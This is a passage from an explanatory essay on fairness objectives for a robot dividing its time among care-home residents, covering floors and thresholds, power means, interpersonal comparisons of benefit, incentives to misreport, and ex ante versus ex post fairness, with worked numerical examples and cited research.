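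Suppose the floor is 11 units of benefit instead of 11 minutes. Ben needs 5.5 minutes to reach it and Cora needs 11, which leaves 49.5 for Ana. The total rises to 170.5, but Ben's benefit falls from 22 units to 11. The highest possible floor on benefit is 36 units, which gives the leximin division. Raising a floor on minutes therefore moves the robot from the utilitarian division toward equal time, while raising a floor on benefit moves it toward equal benefit.

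The two kinds of floor differ most when somebody is hard to help. If Cora gained only 0.2 units a minute, the robot would have to spend 55 minutes with her to meet a floor of 11 units, leaving 5.5 minutes each for Ana and Ben. If she gained 0.1 units a minute, she would need 110 minutes, which is more than the robot has. A floor of 11 minutes would still be possible and would take no more time from Ana and Ben than before, but it would bring Cora only 1.1 units.

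A floor on minutes is also easier to check than a floor on benefit, because a resident with a clock can tell whether the robot provided the guaranteed time, while somebody has to find a way to measure benefit. Everyone also needs to know what to do when the benefit floor cannot be met.

A limit on inequality, unlike a floor, can leave the worst-off person with nothing. In *Optimal solutions with bounded inequality*, Hooker, Elci and Zhang studied a planner that maximizes total utility while limiting either the gap between the best-off and worst-off or the Gini coefficient. The best solution has only two or three levels of utility, and if there are three, the people at the lowest level get nothing. For example, if the robot must keep the gap between residents within 100 units, it gives Ana 100 units, Ben about 65 and Cora none.

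### A threshold for giving up on equality

A guaranteed minimum protects people even when everyone else loses a lot by it. In *Combining Equity and Utilitarianism in a Mathematical Programming Model*, Hooker and Williams (2011) wanted a rule that favors the worst-off person until this takes too much from others. They cite evidence that most people accept such priority in health care but think it unreasonable when taken to extremes. If a patient is already close to the best health that treatment can achieve, moving a little money to someone else may do a lot of good and barely harm the patient.

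Their rule for two people, based on a suggestion by Williams and Cookson in 2000, uses a threshold Δ, measured in units of utility:

- If the two utilities differ by less than Δ, the score is twice the lower utility, plus Δ.
- Otherwise, the score is the sum of the utilities.

Adding Δ in the first case makes the two formulas agree when the difference is exactly Δ.

Suppose Ana and Cora share 44 minutes. Equal benefits would give them 33 units each, for a score of 66 + Δ. Giving Ana all the time would give her 132 units, for a score of 132 if Δ is at most 132. The robot therefore equalizes their benefits if Δ is above 66 and gives Ana all the time if Δ is below 66. Equality lowers the total by 66 units, so the robot in effect follows maximin unless doing so would lower the total by more than Δ.

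With Δ set to 60, the robot leaves Ana 132 units ahead, so Δ is not a limit on the gap it will allow. *Combining Leximax Fairness and Efficiency in a Mathematical Programming Model* (Chen and Hooker, 2021) describes an opposite rule by Williams and Cookson, which is utilitarian until inequality becomes excessive and then switches to maximin. A designer who mainly worries about neglecting somebody may find that rule more natural.

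For more than two people, Hooker and Williams count everyone within Δ of the worst-off person as if they had the lowest utility. Everyone further ahead counts separately. With *n* people, the score is:

(*n* − 1)Δ + *n* × lowest utility + the amounts by which people are more than Δ ahead of the lowest

With the original three residents and 66 minutes, the robot equalizes benefits if Δ is above 90 and otherwise spends the whole afternoon with Ana. Raising Δ from 89 to 91 therefore moves the robot from one extreme to the other.

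This version ignores differences among people near the bottom, which is a serious flaw. Suppose Δ is 170 and Cora falls asleep after 10 minutes. The robot gives her those 10 minutes, but the score is 370 whether Ana and Ben get 67.2 units each or Ana gets 153 and Ben gets 10. Chen and Hooker found that such situations are common in practice, because there are often a few people whom the available resources can help only slightly.

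The solution maximizes a series of scores. The first sets the lowest utility. The second keeps that utility fixed and gives extra weight to the next lowest, and this continues until the next person is more than Δ ahead of the worst-off. The remaining utilities are then chosen to maximize their sum. In the example, Ana and Ben get 67.2 units each. Setting Δ to zero gives the utilitarian result, and a large enough Δ gives leximin.

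Threshold rules can violate the transfer principle when there are more than two people. If Δ is 30, Hooker and Williams's rule gives utilities of 0, 10 and 50 a score of 80. Moving 20 units from the third person to the second gives 0, 30 and 30, but the score falls to 60, because the 20 units counted only while they were above the threshold. Chen and Hooker reply that their scores satisfy a weaker principle, which covers only transfers that take equal amounts from everyone above some level and give equal amounts to everyone below another. They think this may be the only kind of transfer that matters. This view is hard to accept in a care home, where a robot can easily move ten minutes from one resident to another.

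### Choosing the number

Critics object that nobody can justify a particular value for any of these numbers. *A Parametric, Second-Order Cone Representable Model of Fairness for Decision-Making Problems* (2024) notes that the right alpha for an application is often unclear in advance, so researchers usually try several values and check whether they like the results. Chen and Hooker say that alpha has no apparent meaning outside its formula. They prefer Δ because it has the same units as utility, so people can discuss it in terms of the problem at hand.

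The right value of the threshold Δ isn't obvious, though, even in familiar units. Hooker and Williams tested their rule on an illustrative health budget of £3 million. As Δ rose, money moved from heart bypass operations to kidney dialysis, which cost more per quality-adjusted year of life but went to patients with a very poor outlook without it. The results were most sensitive when Δ was between 5 and 6 quality-adjusted years, and most of the bypass operations lost their funding at about 5.6. People who differed only by half a year in their choice of Δ could therefore disagree about whether to fund treatment for whole groups of patients.

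Defenders of compromise can reply that the pure objectives also fix a value of alpha. A utilitarian sets it at 0, so that a one-unit gain to Cora never justifies a loss of more than one unit to Ana, however far ahead Ana is. A supporter of maximin sets it at infinity, so that any gain to Cora justifies any loss to Ana that still leaves Ana better off than Cora. Both choices are strong claims about how to treat people, even though alpha doesn't appear in either formula.

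The reply is right that a designer can't avoid choosing, but it doesn't show that every choice has equal support. Harsanyi's theorem and Hammond's condition support the two extremes, and scale invariance supports Nash welfare. No comparable argument singles out *p* = 1/2. Still, anyone who rejects both extremes already believes that the right exchange rate lies between them, and can try to find it by considering particular cases.

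For example, a designer could ask how many units Ana may lose for Cora to gain one, if Ana has twice as much as Cora. If the answer is 3, alpha is about 1.6 and *p* is about −0.6. The robot then gives Ana 18 minutes, Ben 21 and Cora 27. The same alpha implies that Ana could lose about 5.7 units if she had three times as much. If the designer finds 5.7 far too high, no single power mean can express their view, and a floor or a threshold may suit them better.

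Another method is to judge the results directly. *Fair Influence Maximization* (2020) recommends that users compare the outcomes for several values and choose the most efficient one with a tolerable utility gap. If the largest tolerable gap between Ana and Cora is 50 units, the highest acceptable *p* is about 0.11. Hooker and Williams suggest showing stakeholders the results of several thresholds in typical situations. They admit that the choice is a matter of judgment, but people need to make it only once and can then apply it consistently to later decisions.

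The situations should include unusual ones. A designer might choose *p* = 1/2 because allocations of 33, 22 and 11 minutes look reasonable, without noticing that this square-root rule leaves Cora with about 8 seconds when she is very hard to help.

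## Whether a robot can compare one person's benefit with another's

The care home example assumes that the robot has a scale on which one unit of benefit means the same for Ana, Ben and Cora. No real robot has such a scale, and the objectives differ in how much they rely on it. A designer who doubts that a robot could measure who gains more may have to reject some objectives, even if the moral case for them is strong.

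### What a robot needs to know for each objective

A robot could try to avoid comparing people by letting them vote. Suppose it offers three ways to divide the 66 minutes among Ana, Ben and Cora, in that order: 33, 33 and 0; 44, 0 and 22; or 0, 22 and 44. Each resident votes for the division that gives them more time. Ana and Cora prefer the second division to the first, Ben and Cora prefer the third to the second, and Ana and Ben prefer the first to the third, so each division loses to another by two votes to one. Sen (1999) expects majority rule to be "thoroughly inconsistent" when everyone wants a larger share of the same thing.

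The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the problem isn't limited to majority voting. With three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking if it must respect unanimous preferences, judge each pair of options only by how people rank that pair, and give no single person the final say. Sen argued that rankings contain too little information. It helps to know who is better off than whom, but knowing how strongly each person feels doesn't help if nobody can compare those strengths between people.

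The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes comparisons of levels (Ana is better off than Cora), of units (Ana gains three times as much from a minute as Cora does), and against a zero point (Cora is better off than she would be without help). Each objective uses different kinds of comparison.

| Objective | What the robot must know | What it can ignore |
|---|---|---|
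| Utilitarian | How large one person's gain is compared with another's | Where each person's zero is |
| Leximin | Who is better off | How large anyone's gain is |
| Nash welfare | Each person's zero, and percentage changes measured from it | Whether one person's unit matches another's |

To compare sums of benefit, the robot needs to know how many times larger one gain or loss is than another. If it switches from equal time to spending the whole afternoon with Ana, she may gain more than Ben loses and more than Cora loses, but still gain less than they lose together. Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, uses a case of this form to show that a ranking of gains and losses can leave the total undecided.

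Many compromises between the sum and the minimum need a meaningful zero, even when both levels and gains can be compared. Suppose a designer thinks that utilities of 10 and 10 are exactly as good as 8 and 14. Roberts points out that, without a meaningful zero, the designer must also think 10 and 10 exactly as good as 9 and 12, or 6 and 18, because changing the common unit and zero turns one comparison into the others. The better-off person must always gain two units to make up for each unit the worse-off person loses, however wide the gap becomes. A designer who wants that rate to rise with the gap, as it does under the power means between the sum and the minimum, therefore needs a zero point too.

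Nash welfare can do without a common unit only while utilities stay above zero. *Social welfare orderings for ratio-scale measurable utilities* (Tsui and Weymark, 1997) shows that when utilities can also be negative, the only continuous rankings that respect unanimous preferences and don't depend on any person's unit are those based on one person's utility alone.

### Changing Cora's scale and her starting point

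Two changes to Cora's numbers show how these differences affect the residents. The first multiplies her scale by six, perhaps because a questionnaire marked out of 60 replaces one marked out of 10, so a minute with her now counts as 6 units. The second restores her original scale but adds 44 units that she already gets from her family.

| Minutes for Ana, Ben and Cora | Utilitarian | Nash welfare | Leximin |
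|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 66, 0, 0 | 22, 22, 22 | 12, 18, 36 |
| Cora's scale multiplied by six | 0, 0, 66 | 22, 22, 22 | 22, 33, 11 |
| 44 units from Cora's family counted | 66, 0, 0 | 33, 33, 0 | 20, 30, 16 |

With the new questionnaire, the utilitarian robot spends the entire afternoon helping Cora instead of Ana, although nothing about Cora has changed. Under leximin, Cora gets 25 fewer minutes because the robot now estimates that she reaches 66 units in 11 minutes. Under Nash welfare, the robot divides its time as before.

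Counting the family's help doesn't affect the utilitarian choice. Under leximin, the robot brings each resident to 60 units, and Cora needs only 16 more. Under Nash welfare, Cora starts with the equivalent of 44 minutes. Ana and Ben would still have less than that with 33 minutes each, so the robot gives Cora none.

No objective in the table is stable under both changes, and searching for another won't help much. Sen proved that Arrow's impossibility theorem still holds if a rule must give the same ranking whatever unit and zero we choose for each person's scale, so a designer has to rely on some comparison of benefits between people.

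The comparison can be rough, however. Sen's example is the emperor Nero, whose pleasure at the burning of Rome was surely smaller than the other Romans' combined loss, even if nobody can put exact numbers on either. Suppose a robot knows only that a unit of Ben's or Cora's benefit is worth at most 1.8 units of Ana's. If it gives Ana the whole afternoon instead of dividing the time equally, she gains 132 more units and the others together lose 66 of theirs, which are worth at most 118.8 of hers, so the total is higher. But the whole afternoon would give Ben 132 units in all, worth up to 237.6 of Ana's, while it would give Ana 198, so the robot can't tell whether to choose Ana or Ben.

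Sen would leave two options unranked when their order depends on which scale is used to compare people's benefits. Roberts describes estimating how likely each possible scale is and maximizing the expected total instead. That always produces an answer, but its quality depends on the estimates. *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Pivato, 2009) shows that even very weak assumptions about comparability narrow the choice to a relatively small set of options.

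### What a robot can observe

A robot observes minutes, button presses and answers to questions, so someone has to decide how well these measure benefit. That depends partly on what benefit is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that comparing people's welfare is harder to justify if welfare is a feeling, which only the person having it can experience, than if it consists of resources.

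Minutes are resources, and a clock measures them in the same unit for everybody. But Sen argues that we should also consider how well different people can turn resources into the ability to live well. By that standard, Cora's 22 minutes are worth less than Ana's, because Cora spends most of them hearing instructions again.

Task scores come closer to what Sen has in mind, especially if the task matters in daily life, such as getting up from a chair unaided. But they can still mislead. Cora may need to do ten arm raises to keep being able to dress herself, while Ana does them for fun. A robot that adds up completed exercises treats the two sets as equally valuable.

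Requests reflect willingness to ask as well as need. Sen objects to basing welfare judgments on votes partly because people who don't take part have no influence, although their interests matter just as much. Counting requests would likewise give too little weight to residents who hesitate to press the call button. Waiting times don't depend on persistence, provided the robot notices the need, and they have an obvious zero. But waiting ten minutes for help to the toilet is much worse than waiting ten minutes for a song, so waiting times are a fair guide only among people waiting for similar things.

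Ratings at least come from the person concerned, but the steps between them may represent different gains in well-being. Suppose the robot can raise either Cora's rating from 2 to 3 out of 5 or Ana's from 3 to 5. Adding the ratings favors Ana. This is a mistake if Cora's one step improves her well-being more than Ana's two steps improve hers, and the robot can't tell from the ratings whether it does. Leximin favors Cora whatever the size of the steps, as long as the same rating means the same level of well-being for both.

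Two people who give the same rating often aren't equally well off. Sen warns that people who have been deprived for a long time may come to terms with it, taking pleasure in small things and wanting only what they can get. A resident whom everyone has ignored for years may give a two-minute visit the highest rating. A leximin robot, which gives priority to the worst-off person, will conclude that she is doing well if it believes the rating, and will visit somebody else. Setting each person's worst possible result at 0 and best at 1 creates a common scale, but it doesn't correct for her lowered expectations.

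If the robot knows only how each resident ranks the options, it can use the Borda rule, a voting method that gives 0 points to a resident's last choice, 1 to the one above it, and so on, and adds up the points across residents. Roberts interprets this as a utilitarian's best guess when there is no other information, since any step in one person's ranking is as likely as any other to be the larger. One weakness is that adding an option can change the scores of the others, even if nobody would choose the new one.

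Staff could also judge who benefits more, but they may disagree. Roberts (1996), in *Objective interpersonal comparisons of utility*, examined how to merge conflicting comparisons into a single set. If the comparisons cover only levels and differences of welfare, under mild conditions the only possible method is to adopt one judge's comparisons and disregard the rest, so a care home would in effect have to choose one nurse to make them.

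### When one person's need is greater

Suppose that Cora injures her hip and the exercises now do her six times as much good. The robot receives the same numbers as it did after the questionnaire changed, but this time Cora's benefit has actually increased. A utilitarian robot gives her the whole afternoon. A robot that maximizes Nash welfare still gives her 22 minutes, as Mandal and Gan's ratio axiom requires.

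Defenders of that axiom can argue that a decision shouldn't depend on units. Nebel (2021), in *Utils and Shmutils*, agrees that it would be absurd to accept a run measured in miles but refuse the same run measured in kilometers. But a longer run can still be more tiring. Nebel proposes giving a welfare function quantities with units, such as 6 utils, instead of bare numbers. Replacing utils with a smaller unit then doesn't change the choice, but a real increase in benefit can. Nebel discusses cases in which everybody's numbers rise by the same factor, but the reasoning also applies when only Cora's do.

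Nebel (2023), in *Ethics without numbers*, credits Sen with noticing in 1977 that the usual conditions don't distinguish between having more welfare and measuring it in a smaller unit. If Nebel is right, a designer can't defend Nash welfare just by pointing out that units are arbitrary. Ignoring how much Cora benefits is a separate moral choice, and it is hard to defend once a physiotherapist has confirmed the injury.

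Leximin doesn't reward intensity either. It cuts Cora's time from 36 minutes to 11 because she now catches up with the others quickly. Anyone who thinks an injury should get her more of the robot's help will find this worse than Nash welfare, which leaves her time unchanged.

Need can also mean starting from a worse position. Suppose Cora still gains 1 unit a minute but begins 44 units below zero. The utilitarian robot stays with Ana. Nash welfare now gives Cora about 51 minutes and the others about 7 each, while leximin gives Cora 56, Ana 4 and Ben 6. Nash welfare is therefore quite sensitive to need in the form of a low starting point, and the robot needs to measure that shortfall only in Cora's own units.

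This works only while the robot can bring everyone above zero. If Cora started 70 units below zero, 66 minutes would not be enough, and any division that gave time to both Ana and Ben would have a negative product. The robot could raise the product to zero by giving Ana or Ben nothing, even though that would help nobody.

One repair is to place everyone's zero at their worst result among the available options, so that nobody can fall below it. Nebel shows that an option nobody wants can then decide the outcome. Suppose a robot can bring two people 1 unit each, or bring the second person 3 units and the first none. The products are 1 and 0, so it helps both. Now add an option that would leave both of them 100 units worse off. Measured from there, the products are 101 × 101, or 10,201, and 100 × 103, or 10,300, so the robot switches to helping only the second person. (Nebel's own example adds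 square roots, but the product behaves in the same way.)

### How misreporting pays

So far we have assumed that the residents tell the truth. If the robot relies on their reports, each objective gives them a reason to misreport the information that objective uses.

When the robot maximizes the sum of reported benefits, a person can gain by exaggerating. If Cora claims that a minute brings her 4 units instead of 1, the robot spends the whole afternoon with her, and her real benefit rises from 0 to 66. Ana can win the time back by claiming 5, so the robot ends up serving whoever is willing to claim the most per minute.

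Under leximin, a resident can gain by understating how much the robot's help benefits her. If Ana claims to gain only 1 unit a minute, the robot divides its time so that, by its estimate, all three residents get 26.4 units. It therefore spends 26.4 minutes with Ana, whose real benefit is 79.2 units instead of the 36 she would get by reporting truthfully. Ben and Cora get 26.4 each.

Neither trick works under Nash welfare, but hiding other sources of help does. The robot gives Cora no time when it knows about the 44 units she gets from her family's visits, but 22 minutes when she doesn't mention them. Hiding the visits also raises her time under leximin from 16 minutes to 36, but makes no difference under the sum.

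People can also manipulate Nash welfare by misstating which activities they like. Suppose the robot plays music to Ana and Ben together for 66 minutes. Ana likes only waltzes, which give her 1 unit of benefit a minute. Ben also gets 1 unit a minute from waltzes, but he gets 2 from hymns. If both are honest, the robot maximizes the product of their benefits by playing only waltzes, which gives each of them 66 units. If Ben pretends to dislike waltzes, the robot plays each kind of music for 33 minutes. Ben then gets 99 units and Ana gets 33.

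The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in 1973 that if a group decision has three or more possible outcomes, either one person can dictate the result or someone can sometimes do better by misrepresenting what they want. A 1978 version covers methods that use chance. Any such method that never rewards lying amounts to a lottery between procedures in which one person chooses from a menu and procedures with only two possible outcomes. For instance, a robot could draw a resident at random and do whatever that person wants. Everyone would have a reason to be honest, but if three residents each wanted the robot to themselves, two would always get nothing.

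Residents also gain nothing by lying to a robot that always gives each of them 22 minutes, because it ignores what they report. Other ways to prevent lying work only if people's preferences are limited to certain kinds. Suppose the robot needs a waiting place in a corridor and each of three residents wants it as near their own door as possible. If the robot waits at the middle one of the three doors they report, nobody gains by lying, since a false report can only leave the waiting place unchanged or move it farther from the liar's door. Economists also use payments to make honesty worthwhile, but charging residents for the robot's attention would favor those with more money.

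### Learning from what people do

A robot can watch what people do instead of asking them what they want. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot that serves several people without knowing their preferences at first. Each person shows the robot how they would act, and the robot infers what each of them values and tries to maximize the sum of their benefits. A person who is the only one served wants the robot to learn their true preferences, but when it serves several people, each would like it to learn something that favors them.

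Suppose Ana acts as though she wants hymns 30% of the time, and Ben wants them 60% of the time. A robot that copies the average plays them 45% of the time. If Ben acts as though he wants 90%, the average rises to 60%, which is what he wanted. Fickinger and colleagues show that a widely used learning method is open to such exaggeration and that a person can quickly compute the most effective lie. They compare this exaggeration to what happened with Tay, a chatbot Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Pranksters used extreme messages to teach Tay to make racist remarks in less than a day.

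The pranksters lost almost nothing by posting those messages. People have less reason to lie when they have to live with what they demonstrate. Suppose three residents vote for one of three activities, with ties broken at random, and Cora values them at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. If the others vote for her second and third choices, an honest vote leads to a three-way tie, worth 0.33 to her on average. If she votes for her second choice instead, it wins and she gets 0.4, so she does better by lying. But if each resident also does the activity they vote for, and values it as much as the robot's choice, she gets 0.5 + 0.33 = 0.83 by voting honestly and 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 by lying. Fickinger and colleagues calculate that this change reduces the share of possible preferences for which lying can help from a third to a ninth.

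When people have enough at stake in their own actions, they have no reason to lie, whatever rule the robot uses. Someone who chooses an activity other than their favorite loses at least the difference in value between the two, and that loss is then greater than anything they could gain by influencing the robot.

Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in an earlier paper also called *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, show how this happens in what they call a bandit apprentice game. People take turns controlling a robot, choosing from a fixed list of actions each time. They get the benefit of their own turns, and the robot sees only what they choose. Afterwards it makes one choice for the whole group. With Cora's values, each dishonest turn reduces her benefit by at least 0.1, and the robot's final choice is worth at most 0.5 to her, so she can't gain by being dishonest on more than five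 turns. If the robot goes by each person's most frequent choice, she has to be dishonest on at least half of her turns to mislead it. With more than ten turns, she should therefore make her favorite action her most frequent choice.

Even if people are honest, the robot still needs a way to compare their values. In the bandit game, each person's values add up to 1 by assumption, which puts them on a common scale. Even then, knowing each person's favorite isn't enough. Suppose two people value three activities at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and at 0, 0.4 and 0.6. The middle activity has the highest total, 0.8, but it is nobody's favorite. Fickinger and colleagues propose letting people keep choosing but rewarding them only for activities they haven't chosen before, so that they work down their rankings. The robot then picks at random, usually giving higher-ranked activities better odds. In this example,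 it would pick the middle activity only about 30% of the time.

The method also suits shared activities better than dividing the 66 minutes. If Ana, Ben and Cora control the robot in turn, each may keep it for themselves, in which case the robot learns nothing about who benefits most from a minute. A resident with dementia may not be able to control the robot at all, so it still depends on staff or relatives to judge how much its help is worth to that resident.

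## Whether fairness is judged in advance, each day or over the whole history

Suppose the robot can take one resident around the garden for an hour each day, and the outing would give either Ana or Ben 1 unit of benefit. It can't split the hour. It could take Ana every day, toss a coin every morning, or alternate between them.

All three plans produce the same total benefit, so a utilitarian robot has no reason to prefer one. Most people would object to always taking Ana, but on any single day all three plans have the same result: one resident goes out and the other stays in. To explain the objection, we have to look at the chances each resident had beforehand or at what happens on other days. Taking turns gives the residents equal numbers of outings. A coin toss gives them equal chances, but the numbers can still end up uneven. Over 30 days, there is about a one in ten chance that one of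 them gets at least 20 outings.

### Diamond's objection

*Fairness and risk attitudes* (Bradley and Stefánsson, 2023) illustrates Peter Diamond's 1967 objection to Harsanyi with one donated kidney and two patients who need it equally, would benefit equally and have waited equally long. Giving the kidney to either patient would be equally good, yet many people think a lottery is better than simply giving it to one of them. Diamond said that the lottery gives both a "fair shake".

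If they are right, a planner should sometimes depart from expected utility theory, which Harsanyi's theorem requires the planner to follow. A planner who thinks that an outing for Ana is exactly as good as one for Ben gives both results the same number. The coin toss averages to that number too, so it can't score higher than always taking Ana. Non-utilitarians face the same problem if they judge a plan only by how good its possible results are, for example by applying maximin or Nash welfare to each result. However the coin lands, the result is as good as taking Ana would have been, so they must rank the two plans equally.

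Harsanyi answered that a planner must meet the same standards of rationality as anyone else. Sen replied that this assumes what those standards are. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, find another of Harsanyi's answers deeper: Ana and Ben have already taken part in a "great lottery of life", which might have put either of them in the other's place. On this view, a coin toss adds nothing. But the answer works only if a chance of having been somebody else is as good as a chance of getting the outing. Ben has good reason to distinguish them, since only the coin toss could still get him into the garden.

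Other utilitarians, following the philosopher John Broome, count fairness as part of the result. Staying in after losing a fair draw may be better for Ben than staying in because the robot always takes Ana. If so, adding up utilities favors the coin. Bradley and Stefánsson see some truth in this, but note that it leaves open exactly how to redescribe the results and whether anyone can do so without contradiction. A robot would also need a number for how much unfair treatment harms Ben. If the harm consists only of hurt feelings, the robot has no reason to toss a coin for a resident who doesn't notice the unfairness.

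A utilitarian could also use the coin only to break ties, since that doesn't reduce the total. This would protect Ben very little. If an outing brought Ana 1.01 units and Ben 1, the robot would take Ana every day, although tossing a coin would reduce the total by an average of only 0.005 units a day.

### Deciding before or after the weather is known

Chance can also come from outside the robot, and the designer then has to decide when the robot should apply its welfare function. Suppose the robot has 60 minutes a day to divide between Ana and Cora, and half of all days are sunny. On sunny days Ana gains 3 units of benefit a minute and Cora gains 1. On rainy days Cora gains 3 and Ana gains 1. The robot could apply its welfare function every morning, once it knows the weather. Or it could make one plan covering both kinds of day and apply the function to each resident's average benefit.

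| Objective | Average benefit to each resident, deciding every morning | Average benefit to each resident, planning ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 90 | 90 |
| Nash welfare | 60 | 90 |
| Maximin | 45 | 90 |

The utilitarian robot gives the whole hour to whoever gains more from it that day. A robot that decides each morning gives each resident 30 minutes under Nash welfare, while under maximin it spends 45 minutes with whoever benefits more slowly. If it plans ahead, it acts like the utilitarian robot under both objectives, because the sunny and rainy days balance out.

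Myerson (1981), in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, proved that a rule must be utilitarian if it always leads to Pareto optimal choices and people can expect the same benefits whether the planner applies it before or after chance has played out. A second theorem requires only that nobody should expect less from planning ahead than from waiting. Only utilitarian and egalitarian rules meet this weaker condition together with Pareto optimality and the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the third of Nash's conditions on bargaining. Under Nash welfare, planning ahead must therefore sometimes make somebody's prospects worse.

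A utilitarian designer can ignore when fairness is judged, but other designers have to choose. In the example, planning ahead under maximin doubles what each resident gets on average, but Cora gets nothing when it is sunny.

### Two orders of averaging

A learning robot faces the same choice whenever chance affects its rewards. Fan and colleagues distinguish two objectives, where G is the list of the recipients' returns, W is the welfare function and E stands for the average over everything that might happen:

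Welfare of expected returns: W(E[G])

Expected welfare of returns: E[W(G)]

The robot judges fairness in advance if it averages each recipient's return over the possible outcomes and then applies the welfare function. This gives the welfare of expected returns. If it instead applies the welfare function to each possible outcome and then averages the scores, it gets the expected welfare of returns and judges fairness by results.

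In Fan and colleagues' example, welfare is the geometric mean of two people's returns. One policy gives returns of (1, 0) or (0, 1) with equal probability, and another always gives both people slightly less than 0.5. Each person expects 0.5 from the first policy, so in advance it scores 0.5, slightly more than the second. But every actual outcome of the first policy leaves one person with 0, so its welfare judged by results is 0, while the second policy still scores just under 0.5.

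By Jensen's inequality, E[W(G)] is never larger than W(E[G]) if the welfare function W is concave, meaning that a blend of two outcomes scores at least as high as the average of their separate scores. The geometric mean, the minimum and the generalized Gini function are all concave, so under any of them a policy can score higher when judged in advance than when judged by results, but never lower. For the sum, the two scores are always equal.

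The three plans for the garden, over two days, have these scores under the geometric mean:

| Plan | Outings (Ana, Ben) | Score in advance | Score by results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always Ana | 2, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin toss each day | 2, 0 (25%); 1, 1 (50%); 0, 2 (25%) | 1 | 0.5 |
| Taking turns | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |

When outcomes are uncertain, maximizing the average product, the average geometric mean or the average sum of logarithms can lead to different choices. For example, the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a robot that averaged logarithms would reject any plan with even a tiny chance of leaving somebody with nothing.

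### The dispute over which order is fair

Fan and colleagues maximize expected welfare because they don't want to call a policy fair if it is unfair in every episode and evens out only across episodes. Chouaki, Beynier and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness in Cooperative Multi-agent Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning using the Expected Scalarized Return*, agree. They train a fleet of machines to deliver limited supplies to different types of household, and want each type to get the same proportion on every run. Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, disagree. They argue that maximizing expected welfare can't ensure fairness because the welfare function isn't linear, so a designer has to maximize the welfare of expected returns instead.

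An example that Mongin and Pivato take from Adler and Sanchirico supports both sides. One plan always gives Ana 3 units and Ben 1. Under the other, a coin toss decides which of them gets 4 units and which gets nothing. Under the geometric mean, the first plan is better when judged by results (1.73 to 0), and the second is better when judged in advance by each person's expected units (2 to 1.73). Fan and colleagues can object that the second plan always leaves somebody with nothing. But a robot that maximizes expected welfare one day at a time would choose the first plan every day, and after 100 days Ana would have 300 units and Ben 100. With the coin, each would probably have about 200. Siddique and colleagues can therefore object that a robot can make sure nobody is ever left with nothing and still treat the same person worse every day.

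Much of this disagreement disappears if the robot judges results over a longer period. If it applies the geometric mean to each person's total, the coin toss has the higher expected welfare for any period of six days or more, because good and bad luck tend to cancel out. Fairness in advance is a reasonable substitute for fair results when a robot serves the same people many times and they can make up for a bad day later, but a poor one when the robot gambles with help it could have shared and the loser has no second chance. Nobody can share the kidney, so equal chances are the only equality possible, but maximizing expected welfare gives a planner no reason to provide them.

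Siddique and colleagues don't quite follow their own advice, because their method rewards each action by how much it raises the welfare of the running totals. They prove that these rewards add up, on average, to the expected welfare of the final totals, minus a constant. They treat this as equivalent to the welfare of expected returns, but the two can differ when chance affects the totals. With generalized Gini weights of 2/3 and 1/3, the coin toss between (1, 0) and (0, 1) scores 1/2 when judged in advance, but their method would value it at 1/3.

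Maximizing expected welfare can also mean refusing a gamble that everybody wants. In one of Chouaki and colleagues' examples, one policy gives 5 units to each of two objectives, and another gives either (11, 0) or (0, 11), depending on a coin toss. If the objectives are two residents' benefits, both residents expect 5.5 units from the coin toss, but when welfare is calculated from the results, the coin toss scores 0 and the first policy scores 5. Chouaki and colleagues accept that Nash welfare can violate Pareto optimality when applied to results. They suggest comparing policies by stochastic dominance instead. In its basic form, this ranks one policy above another if, for every level of benefit, it offers at least as good a chance of reaching that level, and for some level a better chance.

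A designer could also combine the two scores. In *Unequal uncertainties and uncertain inequalities*, Gajdos and Maurin (2004) prove that several reasonable assumptions rule out judging purely in advance. Mongin and Pivato describe Gajdos and Maurin's solution as a weighted average of the two kinds of judgment. With equal weights, a policy scores just under 0.5 if it always gives both people slightly less than 0.5, the coin toss scores 0.25, and always serving the same person scores 0. Many people would rank the three in that order. But the economist Marc Fleurbaey points out that such averages can have the faults of both methods. A planner who uses such an average may refuse a gamble that everyone wants, and may also rank one plan above another when their results are equally good whatever happens.

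### Why a robot might toss the coin again

Once the coin has landed, the chances are no longer equal. If Ana wins and the robot recalculates before it sets off, it finds that she is certain to go out and Ben is certain to stay in. Another toss would make their chances equal again, so the robot could keep tossing and never set off. To judge fairness in advance, it has to stick to the result or keep a record of the chance Ben has already had.

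In *When Fair Isn't Fair*, Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues (2020) found that people behave much like the robot that tosses again. In their example, there are 20 lottery tickets for one prize, and one of two equally deserving households already holds the ten red ones. Most people give all ten blue tickets to the other household, so that each has a 50% chance. They then learn that the winning ticket is blue. If they can reallocate the blue tickets, most people divide them equally between the households. The household with the red tickets therefore has a 75% chance overall, because it wins whenever the ticket is red and half the time when it is blue.

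This was the most common pattern in their laboratory experiment, and it did not fade with experience. Many participants chose it even when they had to give all their instructions before the draw. Andreoni and colleagues conclude that people most commonly apply a simple rule consistently, which is to treat people equally at each moment. A robot that learned fairness by copying such choices might undo its own fair draws.

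### Why a fair robot needs a memory

To let Ana and Ben take turns, the robot has to remember who went last. Another of Fan and colleagues' examples shows how much welfare a robot can lose by forgetting. Suppose a volunteer visits one of *n* residents at random, and the robot then has time to visit all but one of them. Each visit is worth 1 unit. A robot that remembers whom the volunteer visited can leave that person out. Everyone then gets 1 unit, and the geometric mean is 1. A robot that ignores the past leaves out the right person with probability 1/*n*. Otherwise, one resident gets two visits and another gets none, so the geometric mean is 0. Its expected welfare is 1/*n*.

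If fairness is judged in advance, however, the robot without memory can do just as well. If it chooses at random whom to leave out, each resident can expect 1/*n* visits from the volunteer and 1 − 1/*n* from the robot, which adds up to 1. The case for memory in this example therefore depends on judging fairness by results.

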